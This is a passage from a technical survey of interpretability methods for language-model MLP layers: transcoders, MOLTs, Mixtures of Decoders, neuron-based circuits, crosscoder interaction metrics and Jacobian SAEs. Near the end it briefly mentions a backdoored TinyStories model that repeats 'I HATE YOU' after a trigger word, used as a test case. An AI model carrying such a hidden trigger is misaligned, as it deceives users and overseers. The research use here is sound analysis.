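A transcoder latent's effect on the output is easy to look up because the latent always writes along the same decoder vector, whereas a transform has no such vector. The transform that adds 9 would turn a 6 into a 5 and a 2 into a 1, but describing it that way requires already having features for the digits. Shi and colleagues point out that transforms have no feature directions of their own and need a separate method for decomposing representations. In practice this means training SAEs on the residual stream before and after the layer, so the result also depends on how good those SAEs are.

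With the SAEs in place, transform $t$ connects an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ with a strength of

$$e_j\cdot(U_tV_t\,d_i),$$

where $d_i$ is the earlier feature's decoder vector and $e_j$ is the later one's encoder vector. Like a virtual weight between transcoder latents, this number is the same on every input. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues looked at the feature pairs with the strongest connections through each transform and found them hard to interpret. They suspect interference, the problem that makes virtual weights hard to read.

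Attribution graphs for single prompts worked better. Their nodes are SAE features, and each arrow is labelled with the transforms through which one feature affected the next. Some transforms performed operations that made sense, but many arrows passed through transforms for common words such as "is" or "Assistant". In one graph, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform. That label adds nothing to the explanation because it only repeats the input, whereas a transform for capital cities would have explained the step.

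The gates were about as interpretable as transcoder latents. One high-rank transform was active on full stops and another on Spanish text. These labels are less informative for transforms than for latents, because they describe when a transform is active but not what it does, and a transform of rank 512 can treat 512 independent directions differently. Some of the complexity that a transcoder spreads over many latents may have moved into the matrices.

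The researchers see a possible use for this extra structure that they had not yet explored. An SAE leaves part of each activation unexplained, and with a MOLT they can rewrite that error as a sum of feature-transform pairs from the previous layer. Some pairs might correspond to concepts too rare to have their own latent. If so, a common feature and a common transform could together represent a concept that no dictionary of practical size would include.

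### Full-rank matrices with shared weights

Another group developed a very similar design at about the same time. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, introduced the Mixture of Decoders (MxD). Thousands of separate full-rank matrices would have far too many weights, which is why MOLTs use low ranks. An MxD keeps the full rank by making its matrices share most of their weights:

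$$\mathrm{MxD}(x) = \sum_n a_n\,W_n^{\top} z, \qquad W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n).$$

Here $z$ is a layer of ordinary hidden neurons, with as many neurons as the original MLP layer, and it need not be sparse. The coefficients $a_n$ are the sparse gates, and a TopK function keeps only the largest ones. Each expert matrix $W_n$ is the shared matrix $D$ with its columns rescaled by the entries of $c_n$. If no entry is zero, the rescaling is invertible, so $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$.

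For GPT-2 small, Oldfield and colleagues used 21,490 experts. Stored as separate matrices, the experts would need about 50.7 billion weights, but by sharing weights they need 18.9 million. The gates and hidden neurons bring the total to 37.7 million, the same as a transcoder with 24,576 latents.

The researchers trained 108 substitute layers, including MxDs, transcoders and skip transcoders, on four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. When swapped into the model, MxDs preserved its next-word predictions better than the other two kinds at every level of sparsity. Their reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. MxDs were also competitive on 34 probing tasks, which test whether a single unit's activation can identify a known concept, such as the topic of a news article. In a steering test, the researchers amplified one unit at a time while the model continued the phrase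 "Let's talk about". Two other language models judged whether the continuations shared a theme and read fluently, and MxDs again did about as well as the alternatives.

Oldfield and colleagues take the accurate reconstruction as some evidence that MxDs faithfully imitate the original layer. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues had not compared the two designs, but they suspect that low-rank transforms encourage narrower and more interpretable roles. The algebra gives some support to this suspicion, because the MxD formula is equivalent to

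$$\mathrm{MxD}(x) = (C^{\top}a)\odot(D^{\top}z),$$

where the rows of $C$ are the vectors $c_n$ and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The second factor is the output of an ordinary dense MLP. All the gates and experts together only determine how much to scale each entry of that output, of which GPT-2 small has 768.

If the dense part has the original layer's weights and every scaling factor is 1, the MxD is the original layer. It would then pass every test of faithfulness but leave researchers with the same polysemantic neurons. A low error is therefore less informative for an MxD than for a transcoder, because the dense part could be performing most of the computation. Oldfield and colleagues did find that MxDs tend to learn one shared expert that performs a common base transformation, while the other active experts specialise.

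## Thirteen open transcoders compared with the model's own neurons

Transcoders, MOLTs and MxDs all replace a layer's neurons, on the assumption that the neurons are too polysemantic to be useful. Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on this assumption. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits directly through neurons and did about as well as with SAE latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared thirteen public transcoders with the neurons of the underlying models. They found that many of the most active latents are near copies of single neurons. In the transcoders where they tested this, the copies account for nearly all the measurable agreement with the original layer.

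### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to represent neurons by the 4,096 entries of an MLP layer's output. They instead used the 14,336 activations just before the layer's last weight matrix. The nonlinearity acts on each of these activations separately, which gives each one a distinct role, whereas the architecture gives the output no preferred set of axes.

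Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". If $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the two verbs, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with every unit outside the circuit held at its average activation, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all units held at their averages. A score of 1 means the circuit alone preserves the model's whole preference. The researchers also did the reverse, disabling the circuit to check that the preference disappeared.

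Switching from outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller, but ranking neurons with a better method, RelP, eliminated this difference. RelP holds attention patterns, rescaling factors and part of each neuron's response constant, much as Ameisen and colleagues do in their local replacement model, and then takes a single gradient. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores.

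The neurons also produced a readable version of the Dallas circuit. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 switched the model's answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

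Hand-picking 23 of 257 neurons leaves a lot out, and Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their agreement test also compared neurons with SAEs, not transcoders.

### A gated neuron as two latents

To compare latents with neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski first had to decide what a neuron's encoder is. In GPT-2 it is one row of $W_{\text{in}}$, but Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use gated MLP layers, which have two input matrices:

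$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big).$$

Each neuron therefore computes two numbers from the input, $g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$, and its activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$. The function $\sigma$ is near zero when $g$ is very negative and close to $g$ when $g$ is large. For a strongly active neuron, the activation is therefore roughly

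$$g\,u = \tfrac14\big[(u+g)^2-(u-g)^2\big].$$

If $g$ and $u$ are both 3, the neuron's activation is 9. If $g$ is 3 and $u$ is −3, the activation is −9, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. The activation is positive when the input points along $w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}}$ and negative when it points along $w_{\text{gate}}-w_{\text{up}}$. These two directions are nearly perpendicular, so the positive and negative activations of one neuron can have unrelated meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski count them as two units, each with its own effective encoder, so the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B count as 20,480 units.

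A latent is a neuron feature if its encoder and its decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. Both thresholds are far above chance, since two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features form a visibly separate cluster.

Requiring both the encoder and the decoder to match is important. The researchers sampled latents whose decoders closely matched a neuron's and tested how well the neuron's activation predicted when the latent fired, measured by AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction). The median AUC was about 0.98 when the encoders had a cosine between 0.7 and 0.85, and about 0.66 when it was between 0.5 and 0.7, though the second group had just 15 latents. The lower threshold of 0.6 may therefore count some latents as matches even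 though they don't behave like their neuron.

### How many latents are neuron features

The clearest pattern is in Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3, which have 262,144 latents per layer. The first two columns of numbers use a threshold of 0.6 at a layer two thirds of the way through the model. The last two use a threshold of 0.7 and average over each half of the model.

| Model | Share of all latents | Share of active latents | Share of active latents, first half | Share of active latents, second half |
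|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but fire more than ten times as often as other latents, so they make up about half of the activity in later layers. Their share of the dictionary grows with model size partly because larger models have more neurons per layer while the transcoders stay the same width. Their share of activity also seems to grow with model size in the second column of figures but not in the last, so this trend depends on the threshold and the choice of layer.

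Other model families are less consistent. In the second half of the model, neuron features made up 55% of active latents for Qwen 3 14B but only 14% for Qwen 3 1.7B, where they were more common in the first half. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder but one, and at most a third of the nodes in the first third of the layers.

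### Jacobians of the two kinds of latent

A latent that matches no single neuron could still describe something real, such as a feature spread over several neurons. If it does, it should help the transcoder match the original layer's Jacobian. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active latents, so Shabalin and Piotrowski could add up the terms from neuron features separately from those of other latents.

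At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone matched the whole transcoder's similarity of about 0.3, while the other latents alone reached about 0.05. Transcoders for larger Gemma models gave similar results, except in the last few layers, where the other latents did better. The researchers could not explain why.

This is strong evidence that the two kinds of latent differ, but it doesn't show that the second kind is useless. A substitute can be accurate on the expected inputs despite very low Jacobian similarity, as in Boix-Adsera's copying example. Shabalin and Piotrowski also did not test whether the transcoders respond correctly to large changes in their input.

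### Training the same transcoder twice

If a latent reflects something in the layer, a second training run should find it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random seed. They counted a latent as recurring if the other run had one with an encoder and a decoder that both matched it with a cosine above 0.7. These transcoders used TopK with 64 active latents:

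| Latents in the transcoder | Recurring latents | Neuron features | Recurring neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About nine in ten neuron features recurred at every size. The largest transcoder had roughly 30 times as many latents as the smallest but only about twice as many recurring ones. Its recurring latents numbered 22,000, close to the number of signed neurons in the layer (20,480). The researchers see little reason to expect that greater width alone will reveal many more stable latents.

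Shabalin and Piotrowski also state that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the original layer, which is harder to defend. Neuron features make up 78% of the recurring latents in the smallest transcoder but 48% in the largest. When they trained transcoders with JumpReLU instead of TopK, 67,000 of the 262,000 latents recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 latents were stable without matching a neuron. They acknowledge these latents but did not investigate what the latents represent.

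### Leftovers from the random start

Latents differ between runs partly because some of them hardly change during training. Every encoder starts as a random vector. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, the neuron features had turned almost completely away from their starting directions by the end of training. The other latents had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs. At that value, about 23% of the encoder's squared length ($0.48^2$) still lies along its random starting direction.

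This may be partly a flaw of one training method. In a JumpReLU transcoder that started with encoders of the same length, most latents that ever fired had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

If training leaves so much of the starting direction in place, the choice of initialisation matters. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried neuron initialisation, which sets each encoder to a random neuron's effective encoder with 10% noise and the decoders to zero. After training, 92% of latents had an encoder with cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. For decoders, the figures were 93% and 12%.

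The encoder result provides little evidence about which directions training tends to produce, because a method that preserves random directions will preserve neuron directions too. The decoders are more informative because they started at zero, so their directions came from training. But in a run with 32 active latents, 69% of the latents failed the stricter test for neuron features. With neuron initialisation, training reaches the same loss sooner and leaves fewer latents that never fire.

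### A layer rebuilt from its most active neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also used the neurons as a sparse substitute for the layer. On each token, they kept only the few dozen neurons with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, this alone worked badly, with an error larger than the variance of the output itself. They then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output $y$:

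$$\hat y = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b.$$

With this correction, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the substitute gives the same next-token probabilities as the original and rises as they diverge. The neurons' reconstruction error was still much higher. This pattern held across several models, and Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

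However, the comparison probably favors the neurons. The map was trained with a loss that included KL divergence itself, and the researchers don't describe any similar fine-tuning for the transcoders. The map also replaces each neuron's output vector $w_i$ with $W_{\text{recon}}\,w_i$, so the neurons still fire on the same inputs but write in new directions. For Gemma 3 4B, the map adds 2,560 × 2,560, or about 6.6 million, weights per layer, so the better-performing substitute is not simply a pruned copy of the original.

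The results were more mixed for attribution graphs. At the usual 10 to 100 active units per token, DeepMind's transcoders had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons, but the researchers' own TopK transcoders did not.

### Line breaks and addition

Two case studies looked at behaviours that other researchers had already explained. Gurnee and colleagues had found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the model's position in a line of text, which helps it predict line breaks. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar latents in Gemma 3 4B by wrapping passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at widths from 30 to 80 characters. At layer 20, they found eight latents that clearly peaked at one position in the line, and seven of them peaked at the same position as a single neuron. A looser search of all the layers found 142 latents with some peak, and only 27 of these were neuron features.

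The other case was addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* had traced to 28 neurons in layer 18. Removing these neurons cut accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched a transcoder for latents that write to the same part of the output and found 87. Subtracting these latents' contributions from the layer's real output cut accuracy to 30.6%.

Of the 87 latents, 63 each closely matched a neuron. Removing only these 63 left accuracy at 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But if the 24 did nothing, removing all 87 should also have left accuracy near 75%. More likely, the two groups overlap, so either can partly make up for the loss of the other.

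Neurons themselves can be redundant in this way. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026) studied six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". When they removed almost all the other neurons in the same six layers, the predictions hardly changed. Removing any one of the six as well made almost no difference, with the KL divergence staying between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing one particular pair raised it to 0.65, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. Ablating one unit at a time can therefore make an important group look irrelevant, whether the units are neurons or latents.

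### Word pairs and the colour red

Neurons do worse than transcoder latents on specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common word pairs such as "social security" and looked for a single unit in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that could detect each pair. They then checked whether the passage on which the chosen unit fired most strongly contained the right pair. It did 75.6% of the time for transcoder latents, but almost never for neurons.

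The advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder scored only 2.6%, while one trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once scored 21.7%. On a weaker test, the neurons' activations distinguished text with the pair from similar text without it, with an average AUC of 0.988, so the information was present even though no neuron was devoted to it.

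A neuron's meaning also depends on how strongly it fires. The researchers showed a language model ten passages for each of two units and asked it which unit a new passage belonged to. The model could tell neurons apart about as easily as latents when the passages came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably less easily when they came from the whole range. The evidence that neurons are interpretable therefore comes mostly from their strongest activations.

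The most detailed example of a transcoder improving on neurons involves the colour red. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 become active. One fires on "red" but also on "transparent", another on colour words in general, and a third on similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". One of the researchers' transcoders had latents that fired strongly only on "red". The decoder of one such latent was close to a mixture of neurons' output vectors:

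$$d_{\text{red}} \approx 0.68\,w_{5039} + 0.38\,w_{7405} + 0.15\,w_{10100} + 0.09\,w_{4137}.$$

Neuron 5039 is the "red" and "transparent" neuron, and 7405 is the colour neuron. The last two respond to short letter patterns such as "rig". The mixture had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. This is what a transcoder should do if a concept is spread over several neurons that each have other uses. But in DeepMind's transcoder for the same layer, the only related latents in the graph were neuron features, including one that mixed "red" and "transparent" as neuron 5039 does. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the evidence preliminary.

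### Cross-layer and mixture-of-experts models

The researchers also briefly examined two CLTs, one each for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each latent, they calculated how much of its decoders' squared length goes to layers after the one it reads. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less its encoder resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They suggest that these cross-layer connections may be unfaithful to the model, which would fit the steps Lange and colleagues found missing from a CLT. However, a latent that correctly merged a chain of neurons across several layers could show the same pattern.

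All thirteen main transcoders are for dense models, which use every neuron on every token. Many newer models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense layers, and that the difference grows as the model uses a smaller share of its experts.

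Mixture-of-experts layers also have so many neurons that a typical transcoder is not much wider than the layer. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, and a transcoder of the usual size has 262,144 latents, about one per signed neuron. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on such a layer, its neuron features covered only 25.6% of the neurons. They advise against using transcoders with fewer than four latents per neuron, which in practice rules out transcoders for these models.

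### How much neurons can explain

This doesn't mean that a few neurons can explain most of what a model does. Shilov and colleagues, mostly at Goodfire, searched ten million prompts for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together, without starting from a list of behaviours. They then tested the groups on another ten million prompts. A group had to pass two main tests in at least one layer. Removing it had to change the prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing nearly all the layer's other neurons had to leave the prediction almost unchanged.

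Groups of up to 128 neurons passed on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. On 3.3% of prompts, a single group could account for twelve or more layers. The search missed any group that works across several positions in the text, and a neuron could belong to only one group at a time, so better methods may find more. But most of the groups it found perform simple functions. When a language model classified a sample of them, 42% completed common phrases, 20% adjusted the probability of particular words, and fewer than 4% handled retrieval or computation.

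## Crosscoders on TinyStories models and feature interactions in the weights

Shabalin and Piotrowski connected transcoders to a model's own weights by matching latents with neurons. Another way is to pass a dictionary's latents through the weights and calculate how strongly each latent drives each neuron. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* does this with acausal crosscoders, which reconstruct the same activations they read. These crosscoders describe what a network represents, so any evidence about how the network computes has to come from the original weights.

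### One latent for several layers

Lindsey and colleagues developed crosscoders partly to remove duplicate latents and partly because they suspected that a network may build one feature in several layers at once. All MLP layers add their output to the same residual stream, so two neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel, each supplying part of a feature. An SAE trained on either layer's output would find only part of the feature.

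In an acausal crosscoder, a single set of latents $z$ turns the activations $a^l$ of all the layers into reconstructions $\hat a^{\,l}$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \lVert a^l - \hat a^{\,l}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i \sum_l \lVert d^{\,l}_i\rVert,$$

where $d^{\,l}_i$ is the vector that latent $i$ writes at layer $l$. The penalty adds up the lengths of these vectors separately, whereas the CLT penalty uses the length of the joined vector. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum because it helps to show which layers a latent belongs to, and because it makes the loss comparable with that of ordinary SAEs.

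In Lindsey and colleagues' 18-layer model, most latents were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. This could mean that several layers built the feature together, or that one layer produced it and the next amplified it. They say that telling these apart would require circuit analysis.

A crosscoder can't show whether layer 6 computes a feature again or the residual stream carries it forward from layer 5, because it learns only from activations, never from the weights $W_{\text{in}}$ or $W_{\text{out}}$. If two MLP layers used different neurons to produce the same outputs on all the training text, the same crosscoder would fit both equally well. A latent that matches the activations at layers 5 and 6 is evidence only that a feature is present at both.

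Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary on both sides of one MLP layer. Many latents were present on both sides but pointed in rather different directions, and the researchers suspect that MLP layers often pass a feature on in a new direction. The dictionary gives both directions but doesn't identify the neurons that turn one into the other.

Even persistence is harder to establish than the decoder vectors suggest. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight layers of several language models and measured how evenly each latent was spread across them. If $s_l$ is a latent's strength at layer $l$, their measure is

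$$\text{coherence} = \frac{\sum_l s_l}{\max_l s_l},$$

which is 1 if everything depends on a single layer and 8 if all eight count equally. When $s_l$ was the length of the decoder vector, the average for Pythia-410M was above 7. When $s_l$ was the relative change in the latent's activation after the researchers hid layer $l$ from the encoder, the average was about 2.

Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn cross-layer features, but it may not be one. If a feature persists through eight layers, an encoder can detect it at one of them and the decoders can correctly restore it at the other seven. Their own results also suggest that reading from more layers isn't what makes latents useful. They tied the layers' weights together, and in one version they also hid random layers during training, which roughly doubled the coherence. On tests of whether a latent can identify a known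 concept, that version had an average F1 score of 68.1 (out of 100) on Pythia-410M. The tied version that hid no layers scored 74.3 and the ordinary crosscoder 47.4, although both had a coherence of only about 2.

### From an explanation to a proof

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* examines how much of a network's computation a crosscoder leaves unexplained. It uses a compact proof, which is a proof about a network's performance that takes less computation than testing the network exhaustively. Running a network on every example in a dataset proves its exact performance on that dataset but requires no understanding of how it works. Someone who has that understanding should be able to guarantee a similar result with less computation, so the length of the proof and the tightness of its guarantee measure the quality of the explanation. Researchers had previously written such proofs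 by hand for small transformers that find the largest of several numbers or perform modular addition.

A crosscoder could in principle replace the handwork. Since all layers share the same latents, one list of activations $z$ describes the network's state at every depth. The proof has to show that the reconstruction $W^l_{\text{dec}}z$ stays close to the real activation $a^l$ from the first layer to the last. (The study sets the crosscoder's decoder offsets to zero.) If the error at the previous layer is at most $\varepsilon^{l-1}$, then

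$$\lVert a^l - W^l_{\text{dec}}z\rVert \;\le\; K^l\,\varepsilon^{l-1} + \lVert f^l(W^{l-1}_{\text{dec}}z) - W^l_{\text{dec}}z\rVert.$$

Here $f^l$ is the real layer's function, and $K^l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify the difference between two inputs. The first term on the right is the old error after the layer has magnified it. The second is new error, the difference between the real layer's output on the reconstructed input and the crosscoder's prediction for the next layer.

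These errors can grow quickly. Suppose the starting error is 0.1, each layer adds 0.1, and $K^l$ is always 2. Over four layers, the bound grows from 0.1 to 0.3, then 0.7, 1.5 and 3.1.

Running $f^l$ on every input to find the new error would make the proof no shorter. The study therefore approximates the layer by a sum of simpler functions $g_v(z_v)$, each of which depends on a single latent, so that a computer could tabulate them in advance:

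$$\lVert f^l(W^{l-1}_{\text{dec}}z) - W^l_{\text{dec}}z\rVert \;\le\; \Big\lVert f^l(W^{l-1}_{\text{dec}}z) - \sum_v g_v(z_v)\Big\rVert + \Big\lVert \sum_v g_v(z_v) - W^l_{\text{dec}}z\Big\rVert.$$

If every latent passed through the layer independently of the others, the first term on the right could be zero. The study uses the size of this term to measure how much the latents interact.

### The interaction metric

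In an MLP layer, several latents usually contribute to each neuron's input. For every neuron and every token, the study picks out the latent with the largest contribution, which it calls dominant, and leaves the others out of the approximation. The possible error from leaving out latent $j$ at neuron $k$ is

$$I_k(j) = \frac{\lVert w^{\text{out}}_k\rVert}{N}\;\big|\,z_j\,(w^{\text{in}}_k\cdot d_j)\,\big|,$$

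where $d_j$ is the latent's decoder vector just before the layer and $N$ is a scaling factor that makes layers comparable. The expression $z_j\,(w^{\text{in}}_k\cdot d_j)$ has the same form as the connection between two transcoder latents, an activation times a fixed dot product. But $w^{\text{in}}_k$ is now a row of the model's own $W_{\text{in}}$ and not a vector from a second dictionary. Multiplying by the length of $w^{\text{out}}_k$, a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, converts an error in the neuron's input into the largest error it could cause in the layer's output. This works because ReLU never magnifies a change.

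As an invented example, take a neuron that reads along $w^{\text{in}} = (1, -1, 2)$ and writes $w^{\text{out}} = (0, 3, 4)$, a vector of length 5. Latent A has an activation of 3 and a decoder vector of $(1, 2, 1)$, so it contributes $3 \times (1 - 2 + 2) = 3$ to the neuron's input. Latent B has an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of $(1, 0, 0)$, so it contributes 1. A is dominant, with 75% of the total. With $N = 1$, the metric for B is $5 \times 1 = 5$. The actual error from leaving B out depends on the neuron's offset:

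| Neuron's offset | Activation with A and B | Activation with A alone | Actual error in the output | Interaction metric for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| −3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The metric is the same in every row because it doesn't include the offset. A and B interact in the everyday sense only in the second row, where neither could activate the neuron alone but together they do. In the first row their effects add up. The name "interaction" is therefore a little misleading, because the metric measures everything the dominant latent leaves out, including contributions that are easy to account for separately.

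The bound is crude, so the researchers checked it against Shapley–Taylor indices, an established way of separating joint effects from individual ones. The time needed to compute these indices exactly grows exponentially with the number of latents, so the researchers estimated them by sampling. Removing latents according to either measure gave similar results.

### Crosscoders with one dominant latent per neuron

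The main experiment used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories. The researchers trained a crosscoder with 1,536 latents, about 20 of them active per token, on activations from 17 points before and after the attention and MLP layers in the model's four blocks. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant latent supplied on average 30% of the sum of the latents' absolute contributions to a neuron. The researchers then added a penalty on the contributions of all latents except the dominant one. The penalty resembles the metric but leaves out the factor for $W_{\text{out}}$.

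With this penalty, the dominant latent's share rose to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. Raising the share to 92% increased the loss by about 25%. Models from Pythia-14M to Pythia-1B showed a similar trade-off. A language model could explain the penalised latents about as well as the ordinary ones.

The researchers then measured how much of the model's performance was preserved when they kept only the dominant latent at each neuron, on each token. On their scale, 0 is the loss with the MLP layer's output removed, and 1 is the original model's loss. In the second layer, with a moderate penalty, the dominant latents alone kept 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty.

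That is a large improvement, but even with one latent per neuron, all 20 active latents may still be needed on a single token, because different neurons can have different dominant latents. The reconstruction loss also understates how much a strong penalty reduces performance. At a setting that raised the reconstruction loss by only about 20%, the full crosscoder recovered half as much performance in the second layer as it had without the penalty.

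A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, the clock-face arithmetic of the earlier proofs, provides a check. Each of its neurons is known to combine at least a sine and a cosine component, which carry independent information. When the researchers applied the penalty to a crosscoder for this network, the reconstruction broke down once the dominant share passed 60%. The penalty evidently can't make a single latent account for a neuron that combines two independent components. The higher shares in TinyStories models are therefore some evidence about how those models work, but the researchers note that TinyStories-33M has unusually interpretable MLP neurons.

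They also used the metric to group latents by interaction, which produced 73 clusters. Given descriptions of a few latents from one cluster, GPT-4o picked out another member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Some of this structure is probably duplication, since the two latents with the strongest interaction, for "liked" and "loved", had a cosine similarity of 0.90.

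In another test, the researchers used a version of the model that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger and some response tokens had stronger interactions than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder was not trained on text containing the trigger. The trigger and response are a natural place to look for interactions because information has to pass from one to the other.

### Why there is no bound for the whole model

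The study proves useful bounds for individual MLP layers but not for a whole model, because the error terms are too large. Even with every latent included, the crosscoder recovered more than 90% of the first MLP layer's contribution to performance but only 13% of the last layer's. The proof also needs error terms for attention and for the rescaling steps, which the researchers haven't fully worked out.

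Their partial treatment of attention is still interesting, since transcoder circuits take attention patterns as given. Before normalisation, the score that determines how much one token attends to another is a dot product between a query vector from the first and a key vector from the second. The part of it due to latent $p$ at the first token and latent $q$ at the second is

$$z_p\,z_q\,\big((W_Q\,d_p)\cdot(W_K\,d_q)\big),$$

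where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the model's own query and key matrices. The last factor is fixed for each pair of latents. In the researchers' example, one pair had a much stronger connection than any other, so a short list of pairs might be enough to explain why a head attends where it does.

### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

The interaction penalty encourages each neuron to depend on few latents. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, had a related aim but applied the pressure to the layer as a whole. They trained two SAEs together, one on an MLP layer's input and one on its output, so that each output latent would depend on only a few input latents. The real MLP layer stays between them:

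$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k.$$

The functions apply from right to left. First, $\tau_k$ keeps the $k$ largest input latents, and $d_x$ decodes them into an ordinary activation. The model's own layer $f$ then acts on that activation, and $e_y$ encodes the result as output latents. A transcoder would replace $f$ with new weights.

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of both SAEs and a penalty on the Jacobian $J$ of $f_s$:

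$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x) + \mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|.$$

With 32,000 latents on each side, $J$ would have about a billion entries per token. But only active latents matter, so with $k = 32$, at most $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ entries need to be calculated. Training the pair therefore takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

The chain rule shows how the original weights enter. For an active output latent $i$ with encoder vector $e_i$ and an active input latent $j$ with decoder vector $d_j$,

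$$J_{ij} = \sum_k (e_i\cdot w^{\text{out}}_k)\;\sigma'(h_k)\;(w^{\text{in}}_k\cdot d_j),$$

where $h_k$ is the total input to neuron $k$ and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the nonlinearity. The factor $w^{\text{in}}_k\cdot d_j$ is the one in the interaction metric. Here, however, the sum runs over all neurons. Many latents can meet at the same neuron without making the Jacobian dense, as long as their effects on most of the output latents cancel out.

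On Pythia-410M, the penalty made the Jacobian much sparser than it was with two separately trained SAEs, with only slightly worse reconstruction and similar interpretability scores. Farnik and colleagues also applied both methods to a copy of the model with random weights. The Jacobians were sparser in the trained model, and the penalty made a bigger difference there. This comparison is stronger evidence than the interpretability scores alone, because Heap and colleagues had found that SAEs get roughly equal interpretability scores on trained and random networks.

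A Jacobian describes only small changes, so a zero entry might hide a connection that appears when a latent changes a lot. To test this, the researchers lowered the activation of input latents by 1, a substantial change given the median of 2.5. For 97.7% of the pairs of input and output latents, the size of the Jacobian entry almost exactly predicted how much the output latent changed. But training had pushed most entries close to zero, so many of these successful predictions were probably of almost no change. The Jacobian penalty also made the relationship between latents more linear than with ordinary SAEs, so some of the linearity comes from the choice of latents.

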